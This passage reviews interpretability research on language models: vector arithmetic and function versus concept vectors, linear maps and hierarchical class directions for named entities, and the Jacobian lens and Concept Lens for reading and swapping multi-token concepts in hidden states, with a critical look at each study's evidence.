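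The sum also combines heads from different layers, even though a direction may not represent the same thing in each layer. Feucht and colleagues justify this mainly on the grounds that it works.

### Which analogies work

All of these arithmetic results come from Llama 2 7B. The word pairs come from the original word2vec tests of 2013 and from a collection made for research on function vectors. In both sets, the pairs were chosen because they fit a neat relation. The candidate answers are only the words in the same task, so Beijing is compared with other capitals and countries but not with Shanghai. Feucht and colleagues also chose an introductory phrase for each task. Without this phrase, accuracy rose slightly for common capitals but fell sharply for currencies, probably because a word like "real" is ambiguous on its own.

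The results combine single-token words with multi-token ones, such as "Athens". They show that the method can handle multi-token words, but not whether it handles them as well as single-token words.

A fixed vector cannot represent some relations. If adding v turned "likely" into "unlikely", and adding v again turned "unlikely" back into "likely", 2v would have to be zero. Relations that link many words to one answer have a similar problem. If the same vector led from both "remember" and "river" to "R", the two words would need identical vectors. The method did poorly on both kinds of relation, and on linking national parks to their locations, a relation that may be too complex for simple arithmetic.

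Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* that language models' answers to analogy problems fit vector arithmetic better than people's answers do. This supports vector arithmetic as a description of good analogies, but the finding is about the models' written answers, not their hidden states.

### Relations that cause an answer and relations that stay the same

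The difference Athens − Greece represents a relation, "capital of", rather than a word. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked whether the heads that make a model apply a relation also represent it the same way across languages and question formats.

They tested seven relations, including opposites, synonyms, translation and plurals, in Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). Each relation appeared in open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They then ranked the heads in two ways:

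- **By effect on the answer.** They scrambled the examples in a prompt, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", and inserted a head's average output from intact prompts. A head scored highly if this made the right answer ("dirty") more likely. The summed outputs of the best heads form a Function Vector.
- **By consistency.** They measured how similar a head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if prompts with the same relation gave more similar outputs than prompts with different relations, whatever the format. The summed outputs of these heads form what they call a Concept Vector.

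The two lists shared none of their top five heads in any of the models. Among the top 100, the overlap ranged from 6 heads in Llama 70B to 39 in Qwen 7B. In Llama 8B it was 28, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about ten, so the two groups are somewhat related.

Function Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Within a format, their average cosine similarity was 0.90. The figure for Concept Vectors was 0.55, so they also retain some trace of the format.

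To compare steering vectors, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two translations into French. The models usually continued translating. The researchers added a vector to the last hidden state to steer the answer back to the first relation. The table shows the results for the opposite of "salty" in Llama 70B. Without steering, "sweet" had a probability of 2% and "sa", the start of a French translation, had 49%.

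| Source of the vector | Largest rise with the Function Vector | Largest rise with the Concept Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The token "su" presumably begins "sucré", French for "sweet". So the Function Vector from French questions encodes both "opposite" and a foreign language, which fits the finding that function vector heads can change the output language of a translation. With the Concept Vector, the output language depends on the prompt. When the whole prompt was about Spanish words, Concept Vectors taken from English questions promoted Spanish opposites.

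Across all the relations, Function Vectors steered more strongly when the formats matched, and Concept Vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. But Concept Vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem able to strengthen a relation already present but not to introduce one.

The evidence is also narrower than the range of models suggests. Opiełka and colleagues tuned the steering strength and the number of heads using only the opposites relation. In Llama 8B, the best setting used a single head for each vector. They took word pairs for five of the relations from earlier research and had GPT-4o generate the pairs for categories and for causes and effects, keeping only single words and two-word phrases. The steering test measures only the first token of the answer, so it doesn't show whether the model would finish "sucré" or any other multi-token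 word correctly.

Patching one head at a time may also understate what the consistent heads contribute. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed increasing numbers of heads from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to continue patterns of words or symbols, such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. Removing the heads with the largest effect on the answer lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads. Removing the most consistent heads lowered accuracy more than random removal in every model, by up to 20.7 points. The consistent heads therefore contribute to the answers, at least for abstract patterns, though the largest loss came only after the researchers had removed almost a fifth of all heads.

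## Directions for named entities and the classes they belong to

Much of the information a model encodes about a named entity is about which classes it belongs to. For example, Babe Ruth was a baseball player, and baseball players are athletes. Park and colleagues worked out how a model could represent such a hierarchy when every concept has a single-token name. In their theory, the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "fish". Adding that difference changes which kind of animal the model writes about, but not how likely it is to write about an animal.

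The theory was tested on output vectors, but "Babe Ruth" has no output vector because it is more than one token. Directions for such names have to come from hidden states. The method for finding them grew out of research on how models recall facts.

### A linear map from a name to an answer

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". By the middle layers, the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" holds many facts about the musician, and later layers have to extract the one that the prompt asks for. Hernandez and colleagues tried to replace this extraction with a single linear map for all musicians, which they call a linear relational embedding:

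R(s) = W s + b

Here s is the hidden state at the last token of the name. R(s) approximates o, the last-layer hidden state from which the model writes the first token of the answer. The map needs no training. Hernandez and colleagues ran the model on eight example prompts and computed the Jacobian Jᵢ for each, which measures how o responds to small changes in s. Averaging over the n examples gives

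W = (1/n) Σ Jᵢ  and  b = (1/n) Σ (oᵢ − Jᵢsᵢ)

Because Jacobians describe only small changes, W underestimated the differences between whole names by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3 in the four relations checked. To compensate, W was multiplied by 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations in GPT-J, approximating each with an affine map from a name's hidden state to the model's final hidden state. For almost half of the relations, the map predicted the same first token as GPT-J for over 60% of new names. It matched GPT-J 88% of the time for the capitals of countries, but only 6% for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J named dozens of the executives correctly.

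A low score doesn't prove that a relation is non-linear, because the Jacobian is only one way to estimate the map. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) instead trained linear probes to reproduce a model's answers to questions about a sentence. The probes worked well for the tense of a sentence, where the Jacobian method failed, though the two methods used different prompts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also trained linear maps, with many more facts per relation. It scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The maps reached 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films.

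The success of a linear map may also depend more on the names than on the relation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each name evoked the answer in the neutral prompt "… is known for". Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the linear map's success, although it used no information about the relation. For example, a country's name readily evokes its capital, but a person's name rarely evokes their father.

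### Inverting the map

If W leads from names to answers, its inverse should show how to change a name so that the model gives a different answer. To make GPT-J write that Miles Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues added this vector to the hidden state of the name:

Δs = W†(o_guitar − o_trumpet)

W† is a low-rank pseudo-inverse of W, which inverts only the directions that W transmits most strongly and drops the rest. Suppose W doubles the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a hundredth of its size, and the desired change in the answer is (1, 0.05), where the 0.05 is noise. The full inverse gives (0.5, 5), so the edit is mostly noise. The low-rank pseudo-inverse inverts only the first coordinate and gives (0.5, 0).

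On average, steering made the new answer GPT-J's top prediction 81% of the time, while the map predicted the model's own answer only 59% of the time. One likely reason for the gap is that b cancels out when one answer is subtracted from another, so errors in b affect only the map's predictions. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and rank for each relation to give the best steering.

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the inverse to find directions for classes, such as "located in France". They apply

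R†(o) = W†(o − b)

to the representation of "France" in each training prompt, average the results and scale the average to length 1. This gives the concept vector v. To classify a new city, they take the hidden state at its last token and choose the country whose vector has the largest inner product with it.

They made two changes so that the answers could have several tokens. The representation o is now the average hidden state over all the tokens of the answer, and it comes from an earlier layer instead of the last one. Substituting the formula for b shows what the resulting vector contains. If ō is the average answer in the examples used to estimate the map, then

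W†(o − b) = W†(o − ō) + W†(mean of Jᵢsᵢ)

The second term is the same for every class that shares the map, so the first term distinguishes France from Germany. The first term is the difference between the country and the average answer, mapped back into the space of names.

This may explain a result that puzzled Chanin and colleagues. When they estimated the map from a single example, accuracy was 69% if the example came from a different class and 31% if it came from the same class. If the only example for "France" is Paris, o − ō is close to zero, and the vector is little more than a filtered copy of the hidden state for Paris. Chanin and colleagues instead suspect that examples from other classes have a regularising effect.

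In Llama 2 7B, the full method reached 81% accuracy in classifying names and 78% steering success. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap, reached 73% and 69%. Using all answer tokens and an earlier layer raised accuracy from 74% to 81% but left steering success at 78%. About 28% of the test answers had more than one token.

### From single classes to hierarchies

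*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formulas to whole hierarchies, an approach called Linear Hierarchical Encoding. The paper estimates a separate map for each step up the hierarchy in each of five domains (locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics), for a total of 12 maps. For example, one map leads from "Babe Ruth" to "baseball player", and another from "baseball player" to "athlete".

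To steer, they change the hidden state h at the last token of the name in every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

The vectors v_new and v_old represent the new and original classes. The factor ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, and β is a strength set once per model, at about 0.1.

They tested two Llama models and two Qwen models, using only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice question. They estimated the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For locations, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. The formula for v still needs labelled examples of each new class, such as Japanese cities for "Japan", so the design tests whether the maps work in new branches, but not whether the method can find a class without examples.

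The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five domains.

| Method | Accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 75% | 56% |
| Support vector machine | 55% | 35% |
| Average hidden state of the class's members | 40% | 16% |

Across the four models, Linear Hierarchical Encoding had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and domain, and the highest steering success in 18 of them.

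In one of two controls, Sakata and colleagues shuffled the class labels of the test names, and accuracy fell from 74–84% to 0.7–1.8%, depending on the model. This control is weak because every name received a wrong label, so any accurate classifier would have scored near zero. Shuffling the labels before computing the class vectors would have been more informative.

In the other control, they replaced each steering vector with a random one of the same length. Steering success in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 56% to 0.14%, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any class vector, so it is a weak baseline. The comparison with the support vector machine's directions is stronger evidence, because those directions come from the same classes.

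The edits also had side effects. When Sakata and colleagues applied an edit meant for one class to members of a third class, 21% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 19% for the support vector machine.

### What the treatment of tokens hides

Chanin et al. and Sakata et al. read a name's hidden state at its last token, which assumes that this state represents the right entity. Rohweder et al. found cases where it probably doesn't. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the strongest association in OLMo 3 7B was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top associations included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. The star name "rho01 Cnc" evoked computer-controlled machining, abbreviated CNC.

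Sakata and colleagues partly avoid this problem by excluding facts that a model gets wrong. But a model can give the right answer by guessing. Chanin and colleagues note that GPT-J outputs Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood. The hidden state of such a name may hold little beyond the surname.

Long class names pose a different problem because Hernandez and colleagues compared only the first token of each answer, so they could not distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton". Of the 69 universities in their data, 29 have names that begin with "University", and Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B answered with this token for 54 of 91 people. A map can therefore score well on this relation without identifying anyone's university.

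Chanin and colleagues and Sakata and colleagues instead score a class name by its least likely token:

score(y) = minₜ P(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Multiplying the probabilities would penalise long names, but taking the minimum can favour them. Suppose a one-token class has a probability of 30%, and each token of a three-token class has a probability of 40% given the tokens before it. The longer name gets the higher score, although the model would write it in full only 6.4% of the time. If the first token makes the rest nearly certain, as "Soccer" might for "Soccer player", the minimum is the probability of the first token.

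An edit also counts as successful if the new class scores higher than the original one, even if a third class scores higher than both. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B where only the lowest class had to change, the share of cases in which the target ranked first rose from 1% to 31%. The 31% figure is a more cautious estimate of how often an edit produces the intended answer.

### How much of the space the classes use

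Steering and reading both worked best in Llama 3.1 8B when W† kept about 150 to 250 of the 4,096 dimensions. Chanin and colleagues found a similar peak, near 200, in Llama 2 7B. The information these methods use therefore seems to fit in a small part of the space.

Different domains use partly different directions. With a single map for all domains and levels, accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 75% to 66%, but steering success fell from 56% to 36%. Using one map per domain raised steering success back to 51%. A map from one domain could often identify classes in another, but it rarely steered them well. Apparently, all the domains share some of the information that helps identify a class, while the directions that change the output are more specific to each domain.

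Sakata and colleagues also argue that the domains share an internal structure. They treated each domain's class vectors as a cloud of points and compared how the points join into groups and loops as the distance allowed between neighbours grows. On this measure, the average distance between two domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and the baselines. However, the baselines were random vectors and the hidden states of nouns from ordinary text, neither of which had gone through the inverse map. The domains may look alike partly because the same processing produced all their vectors. Passing the baselines through an inverse map as well would separate the effect of this processing from a shared structure.

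### Editing one level of a hierarchy

If a model represents a hierarchy coherently, moving Tokyo from Japan to France should also move it from Asia to Europe, while moving it to China should leave its region and continent unchanged. Sakata and colleagues tested this by editing only the lowest class and asking about each level in a separate prompt. The table gives the results for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B, with Tokyo as an example.

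| Edit | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan to China | changed in 42% | kept in 85% | kept in 85% |
| Japan to Turkey | changed in 32% | changed in 55% | kept in 85% |
| Japan to France | changed in 30% | changed in 56% | changed in 63% |

The edits affected higher levels even though they used vectors only for countries. The geometry of Park and colleagues predicts this, because the difference between "France" and "Japan" includes the difference between "Europe" and "Asia".

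But edits often change the broader class without changing the narrower one. After edits like the one from Japan to France, the model ranked the new continent above the old one in 63% of cases, but the new country above the old one in only 30%. So in at least 33% of cases, the continent changed but the country did not. The gap was larger for people. When the new occupation belonged to a different broad group, the group changed in 71% of cases and the occupation in 4%. This result also rules out a simple chain in which the model first computes the new occupation and then derives the group from it.

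Across all five domains, 86% of the failed edits in Llama 3.1 8B left the top answer unchanged.

### Readable classes that are hard to steer

The gap between reading and steering varies widely. The table shows accuracy followed by steering success on facts that all four models knew.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% / 63% | 69% / 14% | 92% / 69% | 96% / 75% | 90% / 65% |
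| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 65% | 53% / 12% | 88% / 64% | 96% / 52% | 75% / 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% / 55% | 62% / 19% | 92% / 46% | 98% / 52% | 81% / 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76% / 55% | 58% / 12% | 85% / 25% | 90% / 46% | 80% / 12% |

Steering was weak for research topics in every model, at 12–19%. In Qwen3 14B it was also weak for people and organisms, although classifying organisms from the model's hidden states was 80% accurate. High accuracy on a class therefore doesn't reliably predict whether its vector will control the text.

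Sakata and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between information that a model encodes and information that it uses. Hernandez and colleagues give an example of unused information. They had GPT-J complete a sentence after the prompt had twice stated it with a false answer, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. Applying the linear map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example) gave the true answer 54% of the time.

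For the hierarchies, part of the gap may come from the choice of layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering success was 40% when Sakata and colleagues edited only layers 1 to 10, 4% for layers 12 to 21, and 0.2% for layers 21 to 30. By the middle layers, the model has probably copied the relevant information from the name to other positions. But the class vectors came from layer 12, so they may not fit the early layers, where editing works best.

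The mismatch is greater in Qwen3 14B, where the class vectors came from layer 25 of 40. Sakata and colleagues chose each model's layers by the average of accuracy and steering success, which can favour a layer whose vectors classify well but steer poorly. Chanin and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, vectors from earlier layers steered better, while vectors from later layers, up to layer 19, classified names more accurately. Neither group tested whether vectors estimated separately for each layer would close the gap.

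The prompt makes a large difference too. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions that listed the possible classes, but Sakata and colleagues also tried plain sentences, such as "Tokyo is part of". In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised average steering success from 56% to 80%, while accuracy rose only from 75% to 79%. For research topics, steering success on this model's own test set rose from 33% with multiple choice to 57% with plain sentences. They don't explain the difference, but a list of options may give the model other ways to find the original answer.

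In the two Llama models, instruction tuning lowered reading accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points and steering success by 7 to 10 points.

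## Reading and replacing phrases in the middle of a computation

Each linear map for facts or classes covers one relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which applies a similar idea to everything a model might output. It uses one linear map per layer to turn a hidden state into a ranked list of tokens. The list can include concepts that the model computes on the way to an answer but never outputs. Because the list contains only single tokens, several newer methods are designed to extend the lens to whole phrases.

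### From hidden states to tokens

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, describe the J-lens as an average of many Jacobians. Each one records how small changes in the hidden state at position t of layer ℓ affect the last-layer hidden state at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. Averaging over positions and prompts gives one matrix per layer:

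J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

To read a hidden state, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and treats the result like an ordinary last-layer hidden state. It applies the model's final normalisation and then multiplies by W_U, the matrix whose rows are the unembedding vectors:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ, as if every layer used the same coordinates. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "black" and (0, 1) for "bird", and the later layers on average swap the two coordinates. Leaving normalisation aside, the logit lens gives the hidden state (3, 1) a score of 3 for "black" and 1 for "bird". The J-lens applies this swap first, so it gives a score of 1 for "black" and 3 for "bird".

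A token ranks highly if the hidden state would make the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to output that token now or later. The top-ranked tokens may therefore differ from the next word of the current text.

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) tested an example where the concept is a phrase. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should think of "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". At layer 24, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth.

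The readout could not list "black hole", because W_U has rows only for single tokens. "Hole" does have a row, but a model writing about a black hole usually writes "hole" only after "black". The Jacobians are computed with the text held fixed, so they don't capture how a hidden state can make "hole" likely by first leading the model to write "black". A reader who sees only "black" can't tell whether the model is representing a black hole, black coffee or blackmail, and averaging the token vectors would lose their order.

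### A fixed list and trained helpers

Gurnee and colleagues proposed two extensions to phrases, the Template Lens and the Oracle Lens. The Template Lens needs a list of words and phrases in advance. For each entry w, it uses texts that lead up to w without containing it. Gong and colleagues, who built their own version, used 200 texts per entry. They averaged the hidden states at the ends of these texts (μ_w), subtracted the average for all entries (μ), and multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix:

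t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. Apart from λ, the formula is that of the Fisher discriminant, so each vector is a probe that separates hidden states just before w from those just before other entries.

The method can find only phrases that are on its list. Gong and colleagues tested it on prompts that each depend on an unspoken phrase. The original list of 12,800 entries covered only 10.8% of these phrases, and tripling it to 38,400 entries raised coverage to 25.7%. When the list contained the phrase, the Template Lens placed it in the top ten in 77–91% of cases, depending on the model.

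The Oracle Lens describes hidden states with free-form phrases instead of choosing from a fixed list. It trains one helper model to turn phrases into vectors and another to propose phrases for a given hidden state. Training rewards the second model for phrases whose vectors can be combined to reconstruct that state. The helper models have to be trained again for each new model and layer.

### How Concept Lens builds a vector for a phrase

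Gong and colleagues' own method, Concept Lens, needs neither a list nor trained helpers. It relies on the model under study to suggest phrases and to supply their vectors:

1. Apply the J-lens to a hidden state and take possible first tokens, such as "black", from the top 100.
2. Show the model the original text with one of these tokens and let it complete a concept of up to four tokens. Keep at most 25 candidate phrases per layer.
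3. Put each candidate into a carrier prompt, which tells the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Compute a vector from the hidden states in the sentence about France.
4. Transfer this vector to the layer under study.
5. Compare the vector with the original hidden state, and rank the candidate together with all the single tokens in the vocabulary.

The sentence about France is always the same, so any systematic difference between its hidden states in two carrier prompts comes from the phrase. The vector for a phrase C is a weighted average of these differences:

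v_C = Σ αₜ (hₜ(C) − μₜ)

Here μₜ is the average hidden state at position t for 300 single-token words. The weights αₜ are larger at positions where the differences for those words agreed better with their J-lens vectors. Reading the states after the phrase also avoids assuming that its last token holds the whole meaning, an assumption Morand and colleagues found doubtful for rare names.

Step 4 deals with the problem that the same list of numbers can mean different things in different layers. Concept Lens looks for a vector v in the new layer s that has the same predicted effect on the output as v_C has in the carrier layer c:

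minimise ‖J_s v − J_c v_C‖² + λ‖v‖²

The second term prevents the method from using a very large vector to reproduce an effect that layer s barely transmits. Gong and colleagues set λ to 1% of the average squared stretching factor of J_s. A direction whose squared factor equals the average keeps 99% of its effect, while one whose squared factor is a hundredth of the average keeps half.

The final ranking depends on the cosine similarity between norm(J_s v) and norm(J_s h), where h is the original hidden state. It does not use how likely the model was to suggest the phrase, because the model is given the original text in step 2 and can produce a plausible phrase by solving the riddle again, whatever h contains.

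Gong and colleagues tested how much the clues contribute by letting the model suggest phrases from the text alone. They used R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that gives clearer results in early layers. Across five models, the right phrase was among the candidates 54% of the time without clues and 62% with them. In Qwen3.6 27B, the clues lowered the figure from 62% to 43%. Finding a phrase among the candidates is therefore weak evidence about the hidden state, and the case for Concept Lens depends on the scoring.

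Its main practical advantage is that it takes little compute to prepare. The table gives Gong and colleagues' figures for Qwen3.6 27B, excluding the compute for the J-lens itself. The hours are for one Nvidia A100 GPU.

| Method | Layers | Preparation | Storage | Typical time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 52 | 0.05–0.1 hours | 5 GiB | 4.4 seconds |
| Template Lens | 52 | 20–30 hours, plus $1,500–2,000 in fees | 43 GiB | 0.6 seconds |
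| Oracle Lens | 1 | 2,000–4,000 hours (estimated) | 169 GiB | 5.1 seconds |

The Template Lens is faster once its list exists, so it may suit someone looking for the same few thousand phrases in many texts.

### Words split in two

A phrase such as "black hole" has no J-lens vector to compare a derived vector against. Gong and colleagues therefore tested step 3 on 500 words that do have J-lens vectors because each is a single token in all five models. They split each word in two ("airport" into "air" and "port"), derived a vector from the carrier prompt, and checked which of the 500 original J-lens vectors was closest to it.

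| Model | Concept Lens | Mean of the two fragments | First fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.0% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.0% | 23.4% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.2% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 99.4% | 66.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.8% | 52.4% | 48.2% |

None of the 500 words was among the 300 used to set the weights. Random vectors scored at most 0.4%. The result fits the evidence on detokenization.

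The closest vector need not be very close, though. In a check with R-lens on three of the models, the right token for these words ranked in the top ten of the whole vocabulary at least 99.6% of the time, but the derived vectors' median cosine similarity with the correct vector was only 0.34 to 0.45. That is far above chance in thousands of dimensions. Still, a derived vector clearly contains much besides the direction it is meant to recover, so adding it to a hidden state can have side effects.

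The fragments are also a weak baseline. The hidden state at the last fragment would be a stronger one, since Kaplan and colleagues recovered most split words from it. The test used only words common enough to have their own token, so it doesn't show how well the method handles rare names or phrases.

A smaller test used 37 pairs of concepts that start with the same token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". A pair counted as correct only if each concept's prompt favoured that concept over the other. Concept Lens got 22 pairs right in Llama 3.1 8B, 26 in Gemma 3 12B and 19 in Qwen3 14B, while averaging the token vectors got 18, 7 and 7. The Concept Lens vectors thus capture more than the first token, but they still failed on about a third to a half of the pairs.

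### Finding phrases that the model does not write

The main test used 2,400 prompts in 1,200 pairs. GPT-5.5 wrote the prompts, each of which required the model being tested to identify an unnamed concept from a description and then state a fact about it. About 37% of the concepts were single words that take several tokens, such as "blackmail", and the rest were phrases of two to four words.

Gong and colleagues chose a set of middle layers for each model beforehand, and counted a method as successful on a prompt if it ranked the concept in the top ten in at least one of those layers. On average, Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6% of the prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the Template Lens. The table shows the results for each model. Its middle columns give the share of prompts for which the right phrase was among the candidates, followed by the share for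 which it reached the top ten.

| Model | Template Lens, top ten | With J-lens: candidate / top ten | With R-lens: candidate / top ten | Top ten if the phrase is supplied: J-lens / R-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9% | 49.2% / 44.3% | 63.6% / 61.9% | 91.9% / 95.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 40.4% / 37.4% | 60.8% / 52.6% | 90.9% / 90.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 21.0% | 41.6% / 31.5% | 65.6% / 55.7% | 98.8% / 90.5% |
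| Qwen3.6 27B | 21.9% | 30.1% / 23.1% | 43.0% / 40.3% | 80.2% / 90.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.5% | 56.4% / 46.5% | 75.5% / 61.8% | 83.3% / 81.8% |

In most of the failures, 89% with the J-lens and 84% with the R-lens, the right phrase was not among the candidates. When Gong and colleagues added it, it ranked in the top ten for 80–99% of the prompts. The difficulty is mainly in finding the first token, since the models completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time when given that token and the text.

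With the right phrase supplied, the Template Lens reached only 67.5–80.8%. But it ranks that phrase against 38,400 others, while Concept Lens ranks it against at most 25 other phrases per layer, besides the single tokens, so the lower score may not mean that the Template Lens's vectors are worse. Giving both methods the same phrases to rank would be a fairer comparison.

To test whether the ranking depends on the hidden state, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates and their vectors fixed and replaced the hidden state with the one from the other prompt in the pair. The share of right phrases in the top ten fell from 61–87% to 1–10%. This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the hidden state, but the test covers only the 8–17% of pairs for which the method had found both phrases by itself.

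A place in the top ten is also a lenient standard. In the same experiment, each hidden state had a list of at most 50 candidate phrases, and the right one came first only 5–13% of the time. Someone who used the method without knowing the answer would usually see several wrong or merely related phrases above the right one. Searching many layers adds to the difficulty, because ten entries for each of 52 layers in Qwen3.6 27B make 520 entries per position, although many will be repeats.

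Success rates can be close to zero when a method reads only a single layer. Gong and colleagues compared Concept Lens with a public version of the Oracle Lens at layer 44 of Qwen3.6 27B, the only layer that this version covers. Concept Lens identified the right phrase for 1.1% of the prompts with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens, and the Oracle Lens's output mentioned it for 2.2%. In this model, the first tokens of the phrases mostly become readable around layers 50 to 60, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better at layers where the phrases are readable.

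A much simpler method came close to Concept Lens in some models. Gong and colleagues ranked the same candidates by how likely the model was to write them after a prompt containing the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, Concept Lens placed 98% of the right phrases in the top ten, compared with 71% for the simpler method. In Qwen3 14B, Qwen3.6 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, Concept Lens led by only two to four percentage points, even though it could use the result from its best layer and the simpler method had only one attempt. In Qwen3 14B, the simpler method ranked the right phrase first 33% of the time, compared with 20% for Concept Lens.

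The success rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Gong and colleagues rewrote 1,518 of the prompts as questions or instructions, Qwen3 14B with the J-lens had a success rate between 0.3% and 4.2%, depending on the wording. Gemma 3 12B reached 43–56% on the same prompts. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 14B may not consistently form the intermediate concept when reading the rewritten prompts. Their annotations show which concept a person would need to solve the riddle, but a model may reach the answer in another way.

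Phrases can still reveal things that single tokens would not. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent puzzle and a version with a contradiction. Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory version and "youngest person" highly for the consistent one. In another example, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when a remark was sarcastic and 4,930th when the same remark was sincere. These examples show what the method could be used for, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often it would raise a false alarm.

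### Replacing one phrase with another

If a vector represents a phrase, replacing it with the vector for another phrase should change the model's answer in a predictable way. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of the country that hosted the 1988 Summer Olympics, and another asks for the capital of the country that contains Mecca. The prompts refer to South Korea and Saudi Arabia without naming them. Replacing the "South Korea" vector with the "Saudi Arabia" vector while the model processes the first prompt should change its answer from Seoul to Riyadh.

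Gong and colleagues made such replacements in both directions for all 1,200 pairs. With vectors scaled to length 1, the edit to a hidden state h is

h ← h − (h·v_old) v_old + β v_new

They removed the old concept from the last 12 positions of the prompt and added the new one at the last few positions, one position for each of its tokens. They set the strength β to the size of the new concept's component in the partner prompt rather than tuning it to produce the desired answer.

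The table gives averages over the five models. A swap is clean if the partner's answer is in the top ten and the original answer is not.

| Edit | Partner's answer in top ten | Original answer in top ten | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 46% | 16% | 40% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 48% | 16% | 41% |
| J-lens version, adding only | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| J-lens version, removing only | 5% | 36% | 1% |
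| Template Lens | 16% | 65% | 5% |
| Adding a random direction | 3% | 94% | 1% |

The partner's answer reached the top ten in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials, depending on the model, and clean swaps occurred in 15.7% to 59.4%. Qwen3.6 27B had the lowest rates and Llama 3.3 70B the highest.

Removing the old concept without adding the new one suppresses the original answer but hardly promotes the new answer. Adding the new concept without removing the old one promotes the new answer but more often leaves the original answer in place.

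The Template Lens did poorly here, although it had read most of the phrases on its list correctly. This may be because its vectors resemble the Fisher discriminant, which Sadeghi and Becker found better for reading than for steering, while Concept Lens starts from differences between averages. But the two methods also use different texts, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

Random directions are a weak control here too. Adding the vector for a third, unrelated phrase would show more clearly whether the new answer depends on the right phrase. The phrase vector may also contain the answer. When the model processes "Saudi Arabia" in the carrier prompt, it may also retrieve "Riyadh", and the edit would then partly insert the answer itself.

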